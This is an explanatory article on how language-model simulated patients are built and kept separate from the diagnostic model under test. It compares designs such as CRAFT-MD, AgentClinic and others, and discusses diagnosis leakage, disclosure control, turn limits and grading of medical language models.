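# Simulated patients in the evaluation of medical language models: keeping the patient separate from the diagnosing model

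## Why the simulated patient is kept separate from the model under test

A simulated patient is a language model that answers a doctor's questions as the patient in a medical case. Researchers use it to test how well another language model, the doctor agent, diagnoses. The doctor agent starts with little or no information about the case, asks questions, may order tests, and then names a diagnosis, which a grader compares with the correct one. The score measures diagnostic ability only if the doctor agent got its information by asking for it, which depends on how far the researchers have separated the patient from the doctor agent.

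### Written cases and what they leave untested

Most evaluations of medical language models use static vignettes, which are complete written cases that the model receives all at once, usually with a multiple-choice question at the end. A vignette typically gives the patient's age, sex, symptoms, history and medications, and often the examination findings and laboratory results. MedQA, the most common benchmark of this kind, takes its questions from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that model accuracy on MedQA rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, compared with a human pass mark of 60%.

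The writer of a vignette does part of the doctor's work by picking out the facts that matter, dropping most of the rest, and translating the patient's complaints into medical language. Shreya Johri, who helped design the conversational test CRAFT-MD, told Harvard Medical School that exam questions often contain "medical terminology or buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process". In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues report that dermatologists who reviewed a sample of CRAFT-MD's cases found technical language in every vignette.

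A model can score well on a static benchmark without deciding what to ask next, which test to order or when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. *AutoMedic* (2025) criticizes static benchmarks for not measuring a model's skill at questioning. This is a large omission if history-taking matters as much as doctors think it does. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the history alone yields 60 to 80% of diagnoses in some settings.

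### Standardized patients and structured examinations

Medical schools faced the same problem with students and hired actors to solve it. A standardized patient is a person trained to portray a case consistently, so that learners can practise and examiners can assess them without risk to real patients. *Simulated patient's feedback to improve communication skills of clerkship students* credits Barrows with introducing the idea in the 1960s. In medical education, "simulated patient" also means a person, which causes some confusion now that computer scientists use the term for software.

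Standardized patients are a regular part of the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Harden introduced in 1975. According to *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, clinical examinations at the time largely tested physical examination and mostly ignored history-taking. In an OSCE, candidates rotate through short stations, each with one task. *Evolutionary trends in radiology assessment* describes circuits of 15 to 30 stations lasting three to six minutes each, with questions, answers and marks that the examiners have agreed in advance. Every candidate faces the same problems under the same marking scheme, and at a station with a standardized patient, the candidate also has to draw out the patient's story. A tester of language models would want both properties.

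However, *Student self-reported communication skills, knowledge and confidence* reports that actors often double the cost of conventional clinical teaching and are hard to standardize fully because so much depends on the individual. Testing software adds to the expense because it requires many conversations. Johri and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, and estimated that human role-players would have needed about 500 hours for the same number.

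### From actors to language models

Replacing actors with software took about a year. A 2023 preprint by Johri's group introduced CRAFT-MD, in which one language model plays the patient and another plays the doctor, and used it to test GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on skin diseases. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 extended the test to 2,000 vignettes across 12 specialties and found that models diagnosed less accurately in conversation than from the written case.

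In January 2024, Tu and colleagues at Google presented AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system. They trained it with simulated patients and evaluated it with human actors. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in *Nature* as *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. In March 2024, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024) presented a state-aware patient simulator in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*. The simulator classifies each of the doctor agent's moves before looking up a reply. They believed theirs was the first evaluation of this type, though the CRAFT-MD preprint is some months older. AgentClinic followed later in 2024 and added a component that supplies test results.

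More recent work has returned to the scripts used by actors who play patients. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, converted 1,638 peer-reviewed teaching cases into MedSP1000, a benchmark for language models.

### The roles in a simulated consultation

Every simulated consultation starts from a case file, which contains the full case record and the reference diagnosis. One CRAFT-MD case describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care who has suddenly developed blisters on his trunk and arms after bowel surgery and sepsis. The simulated patient receives this description, with instructions to answer in one sentence of lay language and reveal only what is asked. The doctor agent sees none of the description, so it has to ask how old the man is, how long he has had the rash and whether he has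 started any new medicine. In the example that Johri and colleagues published, it diagnoses miliaria crystallina, a rash caused by blocked sweat ducts.

Many systems add an examiner agent, which returns examination findings and test results on request. A patient can describe chest pain but is unlikely to know their troponin level, so it makes sense for a separate agent to report test results. AgentClinic calls this component the measurement agent. If the doctor agent orders an electrocardiogram for a patient with a heart attack, the measurement agent might return ST-segment elevation in three named leads. Each request uses one of the doctor agent's 20 turns. Other teams call the component an environment controller or a laboratory physician and divide its duties somewhat differently.

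The grader has the reference diagnosis and decides whether the doctor agent's answer matches it. This takes some judgement, because "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" are the same answer. CRAFT-MD uses GPT-4 as the grader, with a cautious rule that accepts "lymphoma" when the reference is "Hodgkin's lymphoma" but rejects "Hodgkin's lymphoma" when the reference is only "lymphoma". Johri and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate a model's accuracy.

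### Three levels of decoupling

Decoupling means separating the simulated patient from the doctor agent. Researchers can run the two in separate contexts, withhold the diagnosis from the patient, and use a different underlying model for each. A study may separate the contexts without doing the other two.

With separate contexts, the patient and the doctor each run in their own session under their own instructions, and only the spoken replies pass between them. This prevents the doctor agent from reading the case file. Alternatively, one model can write the whole consultation as a script. The doctor's questions in that script may seem well chosen, but the model already had the diagnosis when it wrote them.

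The best evidence on how much this separation matters comes from outside medicine. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B to simulate 90 social scenarios in which characters pursue private goals. They ran the scenarios in three modes. In script mode, a single model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the entire dialogue. In agents mode, the realistic arrangement, each of two separate agents saw only its own character's goals and secrets. In "mindreaders" mode, the agents were separate but could see each other's private information. GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals, and scores were significantly higher in script and mindreaders modes than in agents mode.

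The mindreaders result separates the effect of shared information from the effect of having one author. When the task was to find a friend in common, the mindreaders did about as well as the scriptwriter, so for that kind of task, two sessions that share their information are barely better separated than one. When the task was to haggle over a price, the scriptwriter did better than the mindreaders. A consultation looks more like the search for a common friend, since both parties want the doctor to find out what is wrong. The study used older models and did not test diagnosis, so it is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. Human raters also found the scripted dialogues more natural, so a transcript that reads well is poor evidence that the test was fair.

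Even when the patient and doctor have separate contexts, the patient may reveal the diagnosis in its answers. To train AMIE, Tu and colleagues had it play both roles under separate instructions, and told the doctor that it knew nothing about the patient. However, the patient's vignette included the diagnosis and the management plan, and the patient was told to answer honestly. AMIE also played a critic that had the correct diagnosis and gave the doctor feedback for its next attempt. This is a sensible way to produce training dialogues, but in an examination either the patient or the critic could pass the answer to the doctor.

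Withholding the diagnosis from the simulated patient closes the most obvious of these routes, because the patient then cannot reveal the diagnosis or check a guess against it. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the patient receives the case description and only the judge receives the diagnosis. This is expressly to prevent leakage, in which the doctor agent receives diagnostic information it should have gathered itself. AgentClinic's patient is not given the diagnosis either. *ClinVerse* (2026) splits the patient into an observable patient that talks to the doctor agent and a latent patient that stores the complete record, including the diagnosis.

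The simulated patient can still work out the diagnosis. It is usually a capable language model with extensive medical knowledge, so a textbook account of appendicitis may be enough for it to start giving textbook answers. The case description is also a problem because doctors typically write up cases in retrospect. *MeDxAgent* acknowledges this and instructs the patient to speak as if the illness were happening now. This changes the tense of the answers, but they still draw on the facts the doctor thought worth recording once the diagnosis was known.

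The strictest way to separate the patient from the doctor agent is to run them on different models. A model may find it easier to question a copy of itself, because both phrase and interpret things in the same way. Schmidgall and colleagues raise this as a possible limitation of AgentClinic, on the grounds that language models recognise their own text with high accuracy and tend to prefer it. Their main comparison used GPT-4 as the patient throughout, so GPT-4 was the only doctor agent that questioned a copy of itself.

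Some evaluations use the same model in more than one role. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of general conversation, requires the simulated user, the judge and the system under test to come from different model families. Yet its simulated user and its main judge are the same Gemini model, and Gemini models are among the systems it tests. Its designers tried a judge from another family to see how much this overlap mattered. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), where simulated emergency patients press for treatment they do not need, Gemini-2.5-Flash plays the patient and also sits on the panel of judges. Its designers argue that this is acceptable because the judge sees only finished transcripts and votes alongside models from other companies.

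Even different models may have trained on the same examination questions, and a doctor agent that has memorised a case can diagnose it without questioning the patient. None of the three levels prevents this. Johri and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 the first half of each vignette and comparing its continuation with the real second half. They found no sign of memorised cases, though this method can miss them.

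### Earned evidence and a fixed patient

When the separation works, the doctor agent can learn the facts of the case only by asking for them. In the state-aware simulator of Liao and colleagues, the patient gives a fact if the doctor agent asks about something in the record and denies anything absent from it. If a question is too vague or broad, the patient asks for a more specific one, so "tell me everything" should yield no facts. The transcript then shows which facts the doctor agent collected. An evaluator can tell a model that never asked about foreign travel from one that asked and misread the answer. A static vignette can't reveal the first kind of failure because it supplies the facts up front.

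Separation also lets the evaluator keep the patient constant while changing the doctor agent. If each model played its own patient, a poor score could result from poor diagnosis or from an uninformative patient. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) therefore uses one patient model for all its main experiments, and *SycoEval-EM* and AgentClinic do much the same. Liang and colleagues also control the course of the illness. Their environment controller advances the case only when the original teaching material allows it, so every model faces the same clinical events.

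Conversations vary even with a fixed simulated patient. The patient gives different answers to different questions, and may answer the same question slightly differently on another run, which is why Johri and colleagues repeated every case five times. The ranking of the doctor agents might also change with a different simulated patient.

### Why separation is not enough

Keeping the simulated patient separate from the model under test does not make the patient realistic. Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PATIENTSIM*, object that many studies grade doctor agents without questioning how realistic the simulated patient is, although the grades are only as valid as the patient's resemblance to real ones. Real patients forget, panic, misunderstand questions and hold things back. A simulated patient that answers each question promptly and correctly makes diagnosis much easier than it is in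 a clinic, even if it never reveals the diagnosis.

Research outside medicine suggests that unrealistic simulated users can badly distort the results of an evaluation. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, describe simulated users so cooperative that a system can raise its score by asking more questions, without doing anything to make the user willing to talk. *AutoSim* (2026) compared simulated and real users of a conversational search system, measuring search quality on a scale from 0 to 1. On the harder of two collections, the system scored 0.15 with an ordinary, wordy simulator but 0.02 with real users, so it would have passed an illustrative deployment threshold of 0.05 only with the simulator. The simulator showed no detectable bias on the easier collection, so the error appeared where real users were struggling. It appeared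 even though the simulator was entirely separate from the system under test.

The choice of simulator may affect systems' scores more than their ranking. When Liu and colleagues replaced their own simulator with a prompted frontier model, every score rose but the ranking barely changed. If the same holds in medicine, a cooperative simulated patient could still show which of two doctor agents is better but overstate how well either would do in practice. Johri and colleagues, by contrast, thought their simulated patients might have made the doctor agents look worse than they were, because the patients were sometimes unreliable on questions that went beyond the vignette. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) recommends checking both how any simulator behaves and whether it suits its intended evaluation.

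## How a simulated patient is built and what it is allowed to know

A fictional case can show how designers build a simulated patient. A 34-year-old woman has had a sharp pain on the right side of her chest since yesterday. It hurts more when she breathes in, and she gets breathless on the stairs. Four days ago she took a 13-hour flight home from Singapore, and her left calf has been sore since. She takes the combined contraceptive pill. The reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, usually after forming in a leg vein. Hours of sitting still and the oestrogen in her pill both make such clots more likely.

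### Choosing the case

Most designers start with existing cases written for other purposes. Schmidgall and colleagues used licensing examination questions, hospital records and diagnostic challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many examination questions ask about treatment or mechanism, so Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used one filter to keep only the questions that ask for a diagnosis and another to check that the answer options were diseases.

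Hospital records often list several diagnoses for one patient. In the MIMIC-IV database, about 34,000 of roughly 40,000 patients had more than one. Schmidgall and colleagues took the first 200 of the remaining 6,000 or so, who had only one diagnosis. This gives the grader a single correct answer, but it excludes patients with several illnesses at once, who make up most of the database.

Other teams generate their cases. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MedDialogRubrics*, built 5,200 patients from disease descriptions in medical encyclopedias and clinical guidelines, without using anyone's records. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIPSY*, built 345 patients for psychiatry by taking 115 symptom profiles, covering 23 disorders, from a database based on the standard American diagnostic manual and giving each profile to three personas.

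Generated cases avoid the privacy problem but tend to be typical. Gong and colleagues revise or discard any case that lacks a required symptom, and every profile Shin and colleagues use meets the full criteria for its disorder. A simulated patient with a pulmonary embolism generated this way would probably have a sore calf, although many real patients with the condition have no leg symptoms.

### Splitting the case file by role

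AgentClinic divides each case among four agents. GPT-4 sorts the case into a template with a section for each agent, and the researchers check the result by hand. The patient agent gets the history and symptoms, the measurement agent (the examiner) gets the examination findings and test results, and the moderator (the grader) gets the diagnosis. The doctor agent gets one line describing its task. The traveller's file would divide as follows.

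| Role | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Doctor agent | "Evaluate a 34-year-old woman with chest pain." |
| Simulated patient | Sharp right-sided pain since yesterday, worse on breathing in; breathless on stairs; 13-hour flight four days ago; sore left calf; contraceptive pill; never smoked |
| Examiner agent | Pulse 108, breathing rate 22, oxygen saturation 93%; left calf swollen and tender; normal chest X-ray; raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting); CT scan showing a clot in the right lung |
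| Grader | Pulmonary embolism |
| Nobody, because the file has no entry | Whether she has coughed up blood; an ultrasound scan of the leg |

The doctor agent's opening line needs care. If it mentioned the flight, a capable model could guess pulmonary embolism before asking anything.

The division also affects which skill the case tests. Schmidgall and colleagues publish a pulmonary embolism file of their own, about a 45-year-old man who felt tightness across his chest while walking his dog. He smokes, has high blood pressure and feels somewhat better sitting down. His file does not mention travel, and he denies leg swelling. Everything he can tell the doctor agent fits heart disease at least as well as a clot. The examiner holds the strongest evidence for the clot, a raised D-dimer and a CT scan. A doctor agent could question him perfectly and still misdiagnose him if it ordered the wrong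 tests. The traveller's history, by contrast, should raise suspicion of a clot before any test.

Some designers put all the case information in one place. Zhan and colleagues' simulator holds the history, examination findings and test results, and answers every request itself. In the state-aware simulator, Liao and colleagues put test results in the patient's record, so the traveller would report her own CT scan. In *TeleMedBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare recent designs and report that SDBench, a benchmark of step-by-step diagnosis, uses a single gatekeeper for the case.

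A single holder of the file is easier to build and less likely to contradict itself. If the file is split, the traveller knows only that her calf is sore, so she might deny swelling that the examiner then reports. But a split prevents leaks more reliably. AgentClinic's patient can't reveal the D-dimer result because it never receives it, whereas a patient that holds the whole file has to follow instructions not to reveal it. This difference matters more when the holder has more information. Zhan and colleagues remove the diagnosis from the record before the simulator uses it, but Liao and colleagues found that in their hospital cases the patient's information contained the diagnosis outright. An examiner that knows the diagnosis, like the latent patient in ClinVerse, may also supply results that fit the diagnosis too neatly.

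Zhu and colleagues use scripts that include clinical facts, the speaker's manner, earlier documents, images and a list of things the patient wants to raise. They distribute this material among the patient agent, the doctor agent and the software environment as the consultation proceeds, and neither agent receives the complete script in a single prompt.

### Writing the patient's instructions

AgentClinic instructs its patient to speak only in dialogue, answer in one to three sentences, describe symptoms only if asked and never name its disease. The last rule matters because the patient isn't given the diagnosis but could work it out from details such as a flight, a sore calf and pain on breathing in.

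*Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more passive patient. It answers in no more than two sentences, volunteers nothing and accepts the doctor's guidance. If the doctor agent stops asking questions, the patient asks what disease it has and how to treat it. This stops the conversation from drifting, but it also prompts the doctor agent to commit to a diagnosis and treatment.

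Real patients are often less passive. Zhu and colleagues give their simulated patients an ordered agenda of questions, disclosures, decisions and corrections, each with a trigger. The traveller's agenda might have her mention her calf when the doctor agent suggests that she has pulled a muscle. Some of their cases are real online consultations, and for these they based the agenda on what the patient did. Others are published case reports, which rarely record how the patient behaved, so they adapted the behaviour of a clinically similar patient from the consultations. They describe 62% of the speakers in their public cases as proactive, and in 31% of those cases the speaker is someone other than the patient, such as a relative.

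When a patient volunteers facts, it is harder to judge the doctor agent's questioning. If the traveller brings up her calf unprompted, the transcript no longer shows whether the doctor agent would have asked about it. A trigger at least applies the same disclosure rule to every doctor agent, which is fairer than leaving disclosure to chance. Zhu and colleagues are testing the whole consultation, including how well the doctor agent handles the patient's worries, so losing some evidence about its questioning matters less to them than it would in a test of questioning alone.

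The simulated patient also has to describe its illness in everyday language. A case file might say "pleuritic chest pain", which a doctor would recognise as pain from the lining of the lung, but the patient should say something like "it catches when I breathe in". Most designers leave this rewording to the model during the conversation, whereas Shin and colleagues prepare it beforehand. They give each patient a persona and a stressful life event, and GPT-5.5 writes a short account of how the illness began. The model then describes every item in the profile, including symptoms, duration and effects on daily life, in the first person and without the clinical term. The researchers can inspect these descriptions before the test begins.

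### Controlling disclosure

AgentClinic controls its simulated patient with a prompt alone. The patient model sees all of the patient's facts at every turn and selects which to mention. This requires one model call per reply and usually sounds natural, but preventing oversharing depends entirely on the model following its instructions. In one published exchange, the doctor agent asked about recent infections such as a cold or the flu, and the GPT-4 patient confirmed that it had had several colds and added a stomach bug. Similarly, if the doctor agent asked the traveller when her pain began, she could also mention Singapore.

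Dou and colleagues store the patient's description and a script of questions and answers in a database, in passages of up to 128 tokens (word fragments). At each turn, the software converts the last two rounds of conversation into a numerical representation, finds the four most similar passages and gives them to GPT-4, which writes the patient's reply. GPT-4 therefore sees only part of the patient's record. If the doctor agent asks about travel, for example, the software should retrieve any passage about a flight.

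Retrieval limits the text the simulated patient receives more than it limits the patient's answers. Four passages can add up to 512 tokens, which would cover much of a short case file. A passage about the flight might also mention the contraceptive pill because the two sentences were next to each other. The software always fetches four passages, even if none answers the question.

Liao and colleagues' simulator classifies the doctor agent's messages before answering them. After the opening exchange, a language model assigns each message to one of five categories: a question, advice, a request for a physical action, an unrelated topic or the end of the consultation. The software restricts the model's output to the letter of a category. If the message is a question or advice, a second prompt checks whether it is specific. If it is, a third prompt looks for a matching passage in the patient's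 record and copies it out.

The model that then writes the simulator's reply gets the copied passage, a rule for that category of message and the conversation so far, but not the rest of the record. When the doctor agent asks the traveller whether she has been on any long journeys, the simulator finds the sentence about the flight and doesn't mention her calf. If the doctor agent recommends a CT scan, the simulator treats the advice as a request for the result and reports the clot. Liao and colleagues made the simulator ask the doctor agent to clarify vague questions after noticing that doctor agents could get more information by repeating them.

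One drawback of this control is that a single reply can take four model calls, and any of them can go wrong. If the doctor agent asks whether the traveller has been sitting still for long periods, and the model given the third prompt fails to connect this with her 13-hour flight, she will deny the most important fact in her history. The categories can also block ordinary clinical requests. If a doctor asks her to take a deep breath and say whether it hurts, the simulator should class this as a physical action, refuse, and remind the doctor that the consultation is online, even though her file says whether deep breaths hurt.

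Gong and colleagues break the case into atomic facts, which are single statements such as "symptom: headaches" and "duration: two weeks". The patient must answer from this list. The system checks each reply against the list and suppresses any that conflict with it before the doctor agent sees them. It then adds a warning to the patient's instructions and asks for another attempt. If the traveller claimed to smoke, the system would warn her that her record lists her as a non-smoker. The warning stays in her instructions for the rest of the conversation so that she doesn't repeat the mistake.

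This method checks answers after the patient has written them, which gives the patient more freedom to talk normally than Liao and colleagues' approach of restricting what the patient can see beforehand. The full system lowered the hallucination rate from 0.129 with a prompt alone to 0.049, so Gong and colleagues' description of it as "hallucination-free" is too strong. The check detects contradictions but not oversharing, so the traveller would pass it even if she recited every fact on her list in response to "hello".

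MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, also separates a patient system from an expert system that must ask for missing information, according to Gong and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

Zhan and colleagues use rule-based gating, which replaces almost all conversation with specific requests. The doctor agent starts with the patient's basic details and main complaint. On each turn it may make one request, for the history of the present illness, the past medical history, the physical examination or a named test, and the simulator returns the matching text word for word. A broad request such as "Tell me everything" returns no information. A language model still interprets the requests, with its randomness set to zero and a fixed seed so that the same request should get the same reply.

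Zhan and colleagues also give each doctor agent the complete written case in a separate task. Because the simulator copies the record exactly, the facts are worded the same way in both tasks, and poor paraphrasing by the patient can't explain any difference in scores.

However, each gate can release several facts at once. A request for the history of the present illness could release the pain, the flight and the sore calf together, and the doctor agent would get credit for finding out about the flight without having thought of travel. The copied text also keeps its medical vocabulary, so the doctor agent would be given words like "pleuritic". The method is a good test of whether the doctor agent knows which part of the record to open next, but a weaker test of whether it knows what to ask a person.

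Shin and colleagues use two model calls to keep the patient's replies narrow but natural. The first selects the item in the patient's hidden profile that the question is about. The second receives only that item and its everyday description, and turns them into a reply that fits the conversation. With the traveller, for example, a question about journeys would select the flight, and the everyday description might be "I was stuck in a window seat for thirteen hours".

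The second stage can't reveal the sore calf because it isn't given that fact. This resembles Liao and colleagues' approach, but the smaller units and prepared wording make the patient less likely to use clinical terms or mention neighbouring facts. Shin and colleagues can also trace each new fact to the question that produced it. The weakness is that the first stage selects a single item, while people often ask several things at once. A doctor agent that asked about breathlessness, leg pain and medicines together might hear about only one of them. Shin and colleagues have tried the method only in psychiatry, where a diagnosis depends mostly on what the patient says and there is little need for an examiner.

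### Questions the case file does not answer

No case file covers everything a doctor might ask. The traveller's file has no entry for coughing up blood, which some patients with pulmonary embolism do. It is sensible to ask about this symptom, which adds a point to the Wells score, a checklist that doctors use to estimate how likely a clot is. Each design handles a missing entry differently.

| Method | Reply to "Have you coughed up any blood?" | Main risk |
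|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone (Schmidgall and colleagues) | Whatever the model thinks fits | Different doctor agents get different answers |
| Retrieval (Dou and colleagues) | Whatever the model makes of the four nearest passages | An irrelevant passage shapes the answer |
| Classification (Liao and colleagues) | A denial, or uncertainty | A gap in the record becomes a negative finding |
| Atomic facts (Gong and colleagues) | A plausible answer that does not contradict the file | A consistent invention passes the check |
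| Gating (Zhan and colleagues) | A fixed statement that the patient denies the symptom | A gap in the record becomes a negative finding |
| Selection and wording (Shin and colleagues) | Uncertainty, or a report that the symptom is absent | The patient seems oddly vague or healthy |

When the record doesn't mention a symptom, the simulated patient is most often made to deny having it. This is usually harmless, since most people don't have most symptoms. But the denial may be false, because the writer of the case may have left the symptom out as unimportant or never asked about it. Liao and colleagues publish a consultation with a patient who has an ulcerating lump in the outer ear that won't heal. The doctor agent asks whether the lump has grown or hardened, which is a good question if it might be cancer. The patient says it hasn't, although according to the published labels the record contained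 no answer. The doctor agent later calls the lump probably benign, a conclusion that the denial supported but may not have caused.

A simulated patient that invents facts can present a different case to each doctor agent. The rule that Gong and colleagues use allows any plausible answer that doesn't contradict the patient's list, so the correction system would let the traveller say that she coughed up a little blood this morning. She might then tell the next doctor agent that she hasn't coughed up any, and the two agents would be diagnosing slightly different patients. In the example Gong and colleagues give, a patient with "no known allergies" denies a particular allergy. This is safer than other answers the rule allows, because the denial follows from the record.

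"I'm not sure" is the most honest answer a simulated patient can give to a question about family history or a childhood illness, but it sounds absurd when she has been asked whether she is coughing up blood. A sensible rule for when to give this answer would depend on whether a real patient could be expected to know, and none of these designs includes an explicit rule.

Missing test results are more dangerous, because doctors give test results more weight. AgentClinic's instructions allow its examiner to answer "Normal Readings" if it has no result for a test. Suppose the doctor agent orders an ultrasound of the traveller's swollen leg, a reasonable way to look for the source of a clot. A real scan might well find it, but the examiner has no scan on file and may report a normal one, which would give the doctor agent false evidence against the correct diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues' simulator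 would reply that the test had not yet been performed, and Dou and colleagues instruct their patient to say that it doesn't know the result. Both replies leave the doctor agent without a result but don't mislead it.

One way to reduce the problem is to write a longer file. Dou and colleagues took their 72 cases from a textbook of standardized patient examinations, and each has a script averaging about 37 questions and answers. Many concern minor symptoms, which they included as distractors. A script like this for the traveller would probably include an answer about blood. It also lets the patient speak more freely, since there are fewer gaps to fill by guessing. But someone with clinical knowledge has to write each script, and a benchmark with thousands of cases would need a great many.

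Without a fuller file, designers must choose which errors to tolerate. Tightly controlled patients give stilted answers, refuse reasonable requests or misunderstand unexpected questions, while loosely controlled ones sound more natural but are more likely to make things up or say too much. Tight control seems preferable for comparing doctor agents on diagnosis, because its errors are more consistent and show up in the transcript, but it is poorly suited to testing bedside manner.

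### Limiting the number of turns

The maximum number of rounds in a consultation varies widely between studies. Dou and colleagues allow five, Zhan and colleagues ten, and Gong and colleagues twelve, while Schmidgall and colleagues and Shin and colleagues both allow twenty. Dou and colleagues chose five because the medical models they tested usually offered a diagnosis within two or three rounds. That limit suits those models but penalises a more thorough model that needs more rounds to question the patient.

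The limits aren't directly comparable because a turn can cover more in one study than in another. A doctor agent that asked the traveller about her pain, journeys, legs and medicines one at a time, and then requested an examination, a D-dimer test and a CT scan, would need seven turns. AgentClinic's limit of twenty allows this, even though test requests count towards the total. In Dou and colleagues' five rounds, the agent would have to combine questions. Under Zhan and colleagues' rules, where one request opens a whole section of the record, five requests might be enough.

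Schmidgall and colleagues measured the effect of the turn limit with GPT-4 as the doctor agent. Accuracy was 25% with ten turns, 38% with fifteen and 52% with twenty. It was lower with fewer turns partly because the doctor agent sometimes never gave a diagnosis, so the shorter tests partly measured whether it could reach one in time. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by forcing a diagnosis when the turns run out. Accuracy then fell to 48% with twenty-five turns and 43% with thirty in Schmidgall and colleagues' tests, which they attribute to longer conversations being harder to handle. The 95% confidence interval for the twenty-turn result runs from 44% to 58%, so this decline is less certain than the earlier rise.

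The turn limit can also change which model looks better. Gong and colleagues counted how many questions from an expert-approved list each doctor agent had asked. GPT-5 was behind DeepSeek-R1 after four turns but ahead by the ninth. In Shin and colleagues' psychiatric interviews, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the patient, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 7.3 turns and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 19.4. A ten-turn limit would barely have affected Gemini but would have cut most of Llama's interviews in half. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy at several limits.

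### Grading the diagnosis

AgentClinic's moderator judges the doctor agent's diagnosis with a yes or no. Zhan and colleagues instead give each diagnosis zero, one or two points. For the traveller, "a clot in the lung" would earn two points because it means the same as pulmonary embolism. "Venous thromboembolism", the broader category that also includes clots in the legs, would probably earn one, and pneumonia would earn none. Only two-point answers count towards the main accuracy score. A yes-or-no grader would have to decide whether to accept the broader term, and might not decide the same way every time.

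Liao and colleagues make the last step easier by turning it into a multiple-choice question. For each hospital case, GPT-4 listed four similar diseases alongside the correct one. This avoids disputes over how a diagnosis is worded, but gives the doctor agent a hint. A model that would not have suggested a clot unprompted could still pick pulmonary embolism from the list and link it to the flight.

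Dou and colleagues had two physicians score each conversation against a checklist of key symptoms, tests and diseases, then averaged the two scores. A doctor agent could suggest up to three diseases, but failed the diagnosis part if it offered four or more at once. Without this limit, a model could improve its score by listing every possible cause of chest pain.

A correct diagnosis may be a lucky guess, especially in a case as suggestive as the traveller's. Zhan and colleagues therefore require the doctor agent to give three pieces of evidence, and the grader checks that each appeared in the consultation. An agent that cited a raised D-dimer without ordering the test would lose marks for evidence, even though the traveller's file contains that result. Shin and colleagues measure how much of the evidence required for the chosen diagnosis the agent collected, whether or not that diagnosis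 is right. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong diagnosis with sufficient supporting evidence in 30% of its interviews. A grader that checked only the diagnosis would have scored these interviews the same as wrong guesses made without evidence.

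## Experiments that replace a written case with a consultation

A doctor agent that misses the traveller's clot may never have asked about her flight, or it may have heard about the flight but failed to recognise its significance. The simulated patient may have left the flight out of an answer, or the consultation may have run out of turns before the CT scan. Because all of these can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, researchers have tried to distinguish them by giving models the same cases as text and as consultations, then changing parts of the consultation to see how the score changes.

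### The same case in four formats

Johri and colleagues took 1,800 of CRAFT-MD's 2,000 cases from MedQA's American licensing questions and 100 from an online question bank. Dermatologists wrote 100 new cases, partly to guard against memorisation. The study tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Mistral-v2-7b and LLaMA-2-7b. All four are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current models perform, but the design is still useful.

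Each model diagnosed every case in four formats. In the first three, it read the complete vignette, questioned the simulated patient, or saw only the patient's opening statement and could not ask questions. In the fourth, it read a single paragraph in which GPT-3.5 had rewritten everything the patient revealed in the conversation. The models answered once by choosing from four options and once in their own words. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

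| Model and answer type | Written case | Conversation | Opening statement only | Summary of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, four options | 82.0 | 62.7 | 52.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5, four options | 65.7 | 46.7 | 43.5 | 50.7 |
| Mistral-v2-7b, four options | 63.7 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, four options | 39.5 | 31.9 | 30.4 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4, own words | 48.6 | 26.4 | 13.3 | 27.2 |
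| GPT-3.5, own words | 37.5 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| Mistral-v2-7b, own words | 22.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b, own words | 16.9 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |

Every model did worse in conversation than from the written case, and the pattern held across all 12 specialties. GPT-4's accuracy fell 19 points with answer options and 22 points without them. The second loss is more serious because it removed nearly half of GPT-4's correct answers, while the first removed about a quarter.

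The difference in accuracy between diagnosing from the opening statement alone and diagnosing after the conversation measures how much the model's questions helped. Asking questions doubled GPT-4's accuracy when it had to name the disease without options. It added almost nothing to LLaMA's accuracy, and Mistral, when given options, did slightly better without asking any questions. A model can score well with four options by eliminating wrong ones, so answers in the model's own words are a better test of its questioning.

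The summary contains only what the patient revealed in the conversation, so it tests whether the model had trouble piecing together facts scattered over many turns. GPT-4 did have some trouble with this, since it regained 4 of the 19 points it had lost when the question included answer options. Without options it regained less than one point, which could be chance. Most of the loss therefore remained even when GPT-4 could read its findings in one paragraph. Presumably the summary lacked some of the facts in the original case. It also kept the patient's everyday wording, so the loss of medical vocabulary may explain part of the gap.

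Two dermatologists read 180 of the conversations about skin disease, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that the simulated patient almost never misreported its vignette. The published accuracy of 99.995% would mean one error in 20,000 answers, but 180 conversations probably contain far fewer answers than that. The patient's answers were relevant and complete 94% of the time, and the incomplete ones usually followed several questions asked at once. Technical language appeared in 7% of conversations. The grader agreed with the experts 93% of the time.

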